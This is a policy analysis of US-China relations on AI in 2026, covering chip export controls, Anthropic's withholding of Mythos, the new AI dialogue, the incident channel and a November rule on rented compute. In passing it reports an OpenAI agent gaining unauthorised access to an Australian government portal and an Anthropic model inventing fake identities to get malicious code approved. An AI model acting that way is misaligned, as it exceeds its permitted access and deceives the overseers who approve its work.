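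Beijing's refusal is poor evidence that denial has taught China to distrust American safety proposals, even though the second phrase fits that view. President Trump also denounced efforts to constrain AI, and nobody had denied the United States chips. A government that expects large gains from AI can reject a slowdown without resenting anyone. The refusal is even weaker evidence about the effect of the two listings, since neither reaction mentioned them in Lee's account.

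The effect on the ability to cooperate is easier to establish, because it follows from the rules. Americans may still meet the academy's researchers and read their papers, since US export rules cover unpublished software and technical knowledge but not published information. An American laboratory would need a licence to send the academy confidential tests of, for example, whether a model can help design a pathogen, and officials would normally refuse it.

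Such tests are among the most useful things the two countries could exchange. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants the two countries to act on safety in parallel and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities. He suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, a country should probably want even its adversaries to have it. The licence rules don't distinguish between techniques that mainly improve safety and those that mainly improve capability. The Foreign Affairs article proposes that the two countries discuss how to run tests while keeping the sensitive contents secret. This would avoid part of the problem, though unpublished technical details could still need a licence.

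A listing can also discourage contacts that remain legal, as the Wolf Amendment did in space. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and a cautious administrator may advise against working with a listed institute. Much could be lost, because China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety research since 2017. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 as incomplete, so they do not show what happened to joint work after the listings. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the safer kinds for rivals to share, and researchers could publish much of it openly.

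When the US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it also issued a temporary licence that let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment. A similar licence for AI would be useful in Zhipu's case. An American who finds a way around the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the leading open model in cybersecurity, may need a licence to send the company the details privately. They can publish the method without one, but attackers will then read it too.

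## How China came to agree to AI talks in 2026

Official US–China talks on AI restarted in 2026, more than a year after the incoming Trump administration had let them lapse. By then Washington was offering China better chips than at any time since 2023, while American companies and officials withheld their strongest AI models from China. People who think pressure makes China more cooperative can therefore credit the withheld models for the talks, while critics of the controls can credit the chip offer.

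### Chips that Beijing kept out

In mid-July 2025, the Commerce Department assured Nvidia that it would license the H20 again, three months after stopping its sale to China. It began issuing licences in August, in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, and officials began to consider licences the next month. Allowing H200 sales was a much larger step, because the chip scores more than six times as high as the H20 on total processing performance, the measure used in the US rules.

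Neither offer depended on anything China did about AI safety. The US government wanted a share of the money and hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said as much on television in July 2025, and added that China was not getting America's best, second-best or even third-best chips. Chinese leaders reportedly found the remark insulting.

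On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In July a US trade official said that very few of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

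Full orders would have come to about 750,000 chips. Measured by peak speed, their combined capacity would have been roughly nine times what Cottier and Bye estimated for the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. US denial therefore can't account for all of China's shortage of computing power in 2026, because part of it was Beijing's own choice.

### A model that China could not get

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. At a Track 2 meeting in Singapore, a Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic refused. A company made this decision, not the US government, so it was not strictly technology denial, but Chinese officials would have had little reason to care about the difference. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo as saying that Chinese access to the latest US models had become "politically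 radioactive" in the United States.

The request suggests that some Chinese experts both feared Mythos and wanted to use it. But a model that helps defenders repair software also helps attackers, so Anthropic had a reason to refuse an organisation it could not monitor.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the model's capacity for cyberattacks had raised high-level concern in both countries. Chinese officials had reason to worry because their own models were behind and criminals might soon obtain a similar tool. American spies may already have had one, since Chatham House notes that Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. In August, news reports were still describing Chinese worries about the model.

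### What the Beijing summit produced

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and accounts conflict over what he and Xi Jinping agreed on AI. According to AI Safety in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called upcoming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and said they could start within four to eight weeks. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, in his 15 May *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), listed agreed exchanges on subjects from law enforcement to tourism but did not mention AI. Stan wrote in September that the summit had led to a discussion of shared safety standards but no agreement.

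Four days after Wang's briefing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit therefore produced an agreement to talk but no common safety standards, and Stan is right that nobody signed anything.

The governments also had not agreed on what to discuss. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed to have a broader agenda in mind. Before the summit, he spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, and Chow found that few details had emerged by July.

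Wang's silence could mean that Beijing was less keen on AI talks than Washington, or equally that diplomats had not finished the wording. The ministry had been just as guarded before the visit. Asked about a possible AI dialogue, it said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for Trump's trip. Analysts at Fudan University thought this restrained reply showed that diplomats were already working on the subject.

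### Four months to the first meeting

Bessent's timetable would have put the first talks between 12 June and 10 July. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all non-US nationals from Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended both for everyone a day later. On 26 June Anthropic said the government would allow a few trusted American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. The department lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

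Accounts differ on whether the US government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5. Chatham House reported on 2 July that the government had removed the restrictions on both models and that Anthropic was arranging access for international partners. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users. Chinese institutions gained no access either way, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China. The episode mattered to Beijing mainly as a sign that the US government was now willing to control finished models as it controlled chips.

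The talks did not begin in that period. The disorder in Washington may have delayed them, but Beijing had never confirmed Bessent's dates. Relations were also strained in July, when Vice Premier He Lifeng raised concerns with Bessent about new American trade curbs. Preparations continued anyway. According to Asia Times, Reuters first reported a planned dialogue on 21 July. *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry said on 7 September that the two sides were in communication about AI.

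Chinese and US officials discussed AI on 20 September, eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit, during trade negotiations in New York. He Lifeng, who led the Chinese team, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024.

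MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping AI safety apart from export controls and sending technical experts. In New York, the same officials instead discussed AI and bargained over tariffs and rare earths. Combining the talks made it easier to exchange chips for safety measures, though there is no sign that either side proposed doing so. It also exposes AI talks to trade disputes. At the Washington summit that followed, the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

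### Two texts for one agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced the outcome on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight.

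| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
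| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The two sides disagree most clearly on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing "respects" the American choice (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026), and Chinese officials kept saying "AI".

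Trump prefers "superintelligence" as the term for AI in general, but researchers normally keep it for a system far more capable than any human. A later administration that took the American text literally could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and did not have to go through the channel.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what they would have to tell each other. Before the summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That standard would exclude many incidents. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Chinese engineers might have learned something from the accident, but it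 threatened neither China nor the United States.

An agreement to create a channel still falls short of the third level of cooperation. A government that uses the channel to report an accident admits a failure and may reveal what its models can do. China has another reason not to report one while the chip controls last, because US officials might ask what hardware an escaped model had been running on.

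The two governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the Chinese announcement, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether a bilateral dialogue meant Beijing had moved towards the American approach. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Wang Yi went further on 23 October when he said, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", which Kratsios had just ruled out.

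### Fear of falling behind

Bessent said China came to the talks because the United States was ahead. The timing fits his explanation, since Beijing agreed to a dialogue less than six weeks after the Mythos announcement, which MacCarthy and Schonander call the turning point in the effort to restart talks.

However, some influential Chinese figures wanted talks before Mythos became public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks to resume. In Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Plans for the summit also predated Mythos, since Trump and Xi had agreed in October 2025 to exchange visits. Mythos may still have moved AI up the agenda.

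The agreement's contents are a bigger problem for Bessent's explanation. A government that was afraid of the American lead should have tried to limit American AI. Xi instead spoke about misuse, and Beijing accepted an exchange of views and a channel for accidents, neither of which slows American AI development. In the same month, Beijing rejected Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, which would have restrained American companies too.

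The episode does not support McGuire's prediction that fear of falling behind would make China accept limits. But Amodei's offer is an imperfect test of that prediction, because he also wrote that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese officials could fear the American lead and still suspect that this slowdown would preserve it.

Chinese commentators reverse Bessent's account. According to Asia Times, they say Washington asked for AI talks at the September summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries joined Beijing's AI partnerships in July. Those partnerships can't explain the original agreement, which the presidents reached two months earlier. Each side says the other agreed to talks out of weakness, and neither claim is strong evidence by itself.

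Pressure may also have worked by making Beijing fear future controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggests that Beijing, facing economic trouble at home, wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls. Agreeing to an AI dialogue let it improve relations while conceding little. If this was Beijing's reason, the threat of further denial gave Washington some leverage. But Washington would lose that leverage once it carried out the threat, and could use it to get only as much cooperation as Beijing thought necessary to keep relations calm.

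### What the chip offers changed

Critics of the controls would expect easier access to chips to make China more cooperative. The timing again fits that view, since Washington approved sales of the H20 and the H200 before Beijing agreed to talk. Zhao's appeal in Davos came the month after Trump's H200 announcement. But Beijing let in few of the chips, so the sales can't have given Chinese developers much of a stake in good relations. The US trade representative also said after the May summit that the presidents had not discussed chip controls.

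Chinese leaders may still have valued the offer of H200 chips, even if they didn't want the chips, because they could take the lifting of a restriction as a sign that the US had become less hostile. But the H200 announcement followed the trade truce of October 2025, so better relations may have led to both the chip sales and the AI talks. In that case, the sales were not a separate cause of the talks.

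Beijing does not seem to have believed that Washington was giving up technology denial. Asia Times describes Chinese commentators who expected American controls to tighten further and predicted that this would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. On 1 October, an Economic Daily commentary welcomed the new dialogue but complained that technology barriers still reduce the room for cooperation. That complaint gives little support to the idea that looser restrictions on sales persuaded Beijing to talk.

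China also agreed to AI talks in 2023 and 2024, while Washington was tightening its export controls. Chip sales may have improved the atmosphere in 2026, but China did not need them to agree to talks.

### Washington's change of mind

The American position changed more than the Chinese one. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the second round of talks that China accepted in 2024. By May 2026 Bessent was promoting a new dialogue, and in September he made the incident channel his priority at the meetings before the summit.

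The US government was also changing its approach to AI at home. In an executive order on 2 June 2026, it asked companies to voluntarily submit their models for safety testing 30 days before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut that period from 90 days, according to Chatham House, which thought the government was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had earlier indicated it would not. This shift makes it more likely that American officials had become worried about the technology itself and were not just looking for something to announce in Beijing.

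Americans had other reasons for wanting talks too. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that Washington can learn through dialogue where Chinese AI is heading and where it is weak. She called this "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" and spoke of exploiting vulnerabilities that talks might reveal. This is a sensible reason for Americans to attend, but it would also give Chinese officials who read her remarks grounds to share less.

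It is unclear how hard Beijing tried to revive the talks during 2025. Zhao is a scholar and Fu is retired, so their appeals do not prove that the leadership was asking. Still, a change in Washington explains why talks stopped in January 2025 and resumed in 2026 better than either chips or fear does. It also fits McGuire's own belief that the Chinese government had long wanted an AI dialogue. If he is right, pressure explains less of China's decision to talk.

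The incident channel is harder to explain this way. The two governments failed to create one under Biden, but Beijing accepted the idea in September 2026, so something had probably changed in China too.

Greater alarm about AI is the most likely reason China agreed to the talks. In 2024, Jake Sullivan thought Chinese leaders found the danger of losing control of AI abstract. It was less abstract by late 2026, after Mythos, the break-in at the Australian portal and the August report that an Anthropic model had invented fake identities to get malicious code approved. A broader improvement in relations may also have helped, as the US and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither explanation depends on China being short of chips or having been offered more of them.

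### Why the case is hard to read

Chip sales affect a country more slowly than the denial of models. A laboratory that buys H200s may take many months to produce a better model with them, while a power company that cannot use Mythos to find flaws in its software is exposed as soon as an attacker has a similar tool. If Washington offers chips and withholds models in the same year, the lack of models could strongly affect Beijing before the chips have any effect. The May 2026 talks might then look like a success for denial even if chip sales would have done more for cooperation over several years.

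Different organizations also set the two policies. The Commerce Department licensed the chips, while Anthropic kept Mythos from China in April, two months before any government order. Beijing could have seen a single American strategy of selling China older chips but never the best models, which would justify distrust of any American proposal. Or it could have seen a divided country in which the president wanted sales and a prominent company wanted containment, which would give it a reason to deal with Trump directly.

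Dividing the year into periods does not solve the problem. From July 2025 to early April 2026, Washington was making more chips available, and no American company had yet announced a model like Mythos. No official AI talks followed, but the US government was not seeking any for most of that time, so China had no chance to accept or refuse. After 7 April, Mythos was out of China's reach, and Washington became interested in talks within weeks. Washington never changed only its chip policy or only its model policy during a period when it wanted talks. A new chip control imposed during the dialogue would be a cleaner test, because both governments would already have said they wanted to talk.

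## The November 2026 chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, seven weeks after the United States agreed to the SI Dialogue, the Commerce Department released a rule that tightened chip controls again. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's reaction is the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether new technology denial makes it less willing to cooperate on AI safety.

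### A limit on rented compute

Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them abroad. The US required a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian company could buy them and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will supply "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later begins renting out that much compute to such companies. Officials decide applications case by case.

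The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Training a leading model takes far more chips than that. A Chinese developer could rent up to the limit from several data centres, but without fast links between them, the rented chips would be of little use for training a large model.

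The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Governments that tolerate evasion may themselves face import restrictions or tighter controls. Another provision makes it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

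Some parts of the rule are less strict. Chinese companies may still rent chips for recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what each user sees. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, which Washington had never enforced. Chinese customers could still apply to buy the H200.

Chris McGuire had called for a ban on such rentals shortly before, according to MacCarthy. The rule stops short of a ban, but it is a large step towards the maximum pressure McGuire wants. The denial is also unconditional, because the rule's stated purpose is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and no promise about AI safety would serve that purpose.

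The US Treasury was responsible for both the rule and the talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also agreed the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Less than a week before the rule, he defended the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him saying that it would help prevent misunderstandings. Silicon Ranch had proposed giving controls and engagement to different organisations, but Chinese officials were dealing with one department that did both, so they had good reason to connect the two.

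### What observers expected

The rule followed calls from politicians in both American parties for tighter controls on chips.

On 12 November the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal was "extinguishing already faint hopes for cooperation" on AI safety. MacCarthy, who quotes her, disagreed the next day. He thought the AI talks would survive, though he expected tighter controls because the Commerce Department had announced that it was finalising rules on rented chips.

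MacCarthy thinks China's leaders prefer a temporary gap in computing power to permanent dependence on American chips. If he is right, a new chip control should anger Beijing less than the loss of something it valued, because Beijing was already trying to stop relying on American chips. Its reluctance to let in the H200 supports his view. But Chinese companies were renting enough compute abroad for Washington to write a rule about it, so their needs differed from the government's long-term plan.

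Thorbecke's prediction is harder to check than MacCarthy's. Two governments can keep meeting after any real hope of cooperation has gone, so continued talks would not prove her wrong. She was also writing about the scandal, four days before the rule came out.

### Protest without immediate retaliation

China objected on 17 November through two ministries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests. The Commerce Ministry made the stronger threat, warning that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also said it hoped the two countries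 could settle their differences through consultation.

Both ministries complained that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. This accusation is more directly relevant to future cooperation than the charge of coercion. If Beijing believes that Washington makes an agreement in September and goes against it in November, it has less reason to make concessions in the next one. However, neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue or threatened to leave it.

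China does not seem to have carried out its threat by early December. It has retaliated against other American restrictions, sometimes much faster. In December 2024 it banned mineral exports to the United States one day after new chip controls. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 Beijing responded to a series of US restrictions on Chinese companies by tightening export controls on drones and their components, starting a security review of imported printers and copiers, and putting six American organisations on a sanctions list. Seven weeks later China agreed to the AI dialogue. Retaliation over trade and technology therefore does not rule out AI talks, and the lack of retaliation in November is not a sign that China accepted the rule.

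Beijing may also be holding back while there is still a chance of softening the rule's terms. The Commerce Department is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence.

### What the presidents said about AI

Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies that China hosted.

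The fullest official account in English is the Xinhua report published by Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only joint result in the report is a decision to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

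The published report of the presidents' meeting does not mention the chip rule. Xi asked only that each side address the other's economic concerns. In the longer Chinese-language version, he also said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating. Beijing left public protest against the rule to its ministries, although Xi may have said more in private.

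The presidents also did not resolve the dispute over global AI rules, which the Trump administration opposes. According to the published account, Xi did not bring up the United Nations, Beijing's preferred forum, so the two sides could agree that AI needs human control without settling who should make the rules.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific result in a television interview (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and he added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

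China's account, published by Xinhua, does not mention military decisions in either its English or Chinese version, and Beijing does not seem to have commented on Bessent's claim since. Bessent was defending his own negotiations and may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as an agreement on military AI. But Beijing's silence is weak evidence that no agreement exists. Beijing took several days to confirm the AI talks after the May summit, and the presidents may have reached an understanding on military AI that it preferred not to publish. For now, the agreement is best treated as an American claim.

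If the claim is accurate, the agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It could also apply to a missile strike or an invasion. But neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves a list of targets that an AI system has chosen is "involved" in the decision, even if he has only seconds to look at it. So although the agreement is worded as a limit, it is in practice only a shared principle, like the 2024 statement.

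China would have given up very little by agreeing. Beijing had already called for human control of AI in its October 2023 initiative, and no government is likely to want its weapons to start a war without its permission. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That helps explain how the agreement could survive a new chip control, because China could accept the principle without slowing any laboratory or reducing its chance of catching up.

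AsiaOne reports that Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. He also said that the new rule had curtailed remote access to chips. A Chinese official who already suspected that the United States was using talk of safety to hold China back would have found support for that view in the announcement of the agreement itself.

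### Whether the dialogue met

Both governments had promised that the dialogue would hold an exchange in November, but it is unclear whether it did. MacCarthy wrote that the two sides had scheduled technical discussions before the presidents met, so the discussions would have fallen in the same week as the rule. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions such a meeting.

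A technical meeting that week would be better evidence of China's willingness to cooperate than the summit. Xi could not easily have refused to see Trump at a gathering he was hosting, but officials can postpone a meeting of experts with little embarrassment. If Chinese experts met their American counterparts just after the rule came out, Beijing chose to continue the AI talks when it could easily have postponed them in protest. A postponement would be harder to interpret, since either government might have asked for it, and the reason might have been anger about chips or a crowded week.

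### Beijing's other reasons to stay calm

China had a good deal to lose in November if a new ban on mineral exports started a quarrel with the United States. Ng lists the results of the earlier 2026 summits, including a plan to cut tariffs on US$30 billion of trade and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, three days before the rule. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne reports that they would probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

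Xi also had diplomatic reasons. As host, he wanted to show that China could keep good relations with Washington while promoting free trade in the region. In the Chinese account, Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, a position that matters greatly to Beijing.

Trump needed results too, because his party had just lost the midterm elections. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that a deal on farm goods could help Trump in agricultural states, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easier than AI and chip controls. Trump's interest in selling more farm goods to China made him easier for Beijing to deal with, which gave it another reason to overlook the rule.

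The trade interests explain why Xi met Trump and avoided a public argument, but they do not fully explain why he raised AI safety. If the rule had made cooperation on AI politically unacceptable in Beijing, Xi could have discussed tariffs and farm goods and left AI out. Instead, he asked for more coordination on AI two days after his ministries had condemned the rule. This is evidence against the view that denial makes China refuse AI cooperation altogether. The evidence is modest because the remark did not commit China to anything, and Xi had reason to please an American government that was promoting the dialogue.

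### The effects that would take longer

The summit came too soon to test McGuire's theory. He expects China to concede more as it falls further behind, but on 19 November the rule had hardly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers. Data centres already serving them still had their 90 days. Even after February, a shortage of rented chips would take months to lead to weaker models, and Chinese leaders would then have to conclude they could not catch up. The case can therefore show how Beijing reacts to an American decision, but not yet how it behaves once the decision has weakened China.

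The summit is also an imperfect test of whether the rule made China more distrustful. Beijing knew the rule was coming because the Commerce Department had announced its plans the week before, and some Chinese officials had long expected tighter controls. A government that already expects denial may react calmly to another restriction while becoming less willing to open its data centres to American inspectors. No one in Shenzhen asked China to admit inspectors or hold back a model, so the meeting doesn't show how the rule affected its willingness to accept limits or verification.

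The US may deny China more technology. MacCarthy lists several measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would make companies track their chips to stop smuggling, and a third would press American allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Leading members of both parties in the House appeared to support tighter controls.

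If the trade truce ends in January and China keeps attending AI talks under tighter controls, trade will be a less convincing explanation for its cooperation. The incident channel would be a harder test of China's willingness to cooperate, because reporting a serious accident in one of its own laboratories would reveal a weakness to the country restricting its access to chips. That would be a bigger concession than anything Beijing agreed to in Shenzhen.
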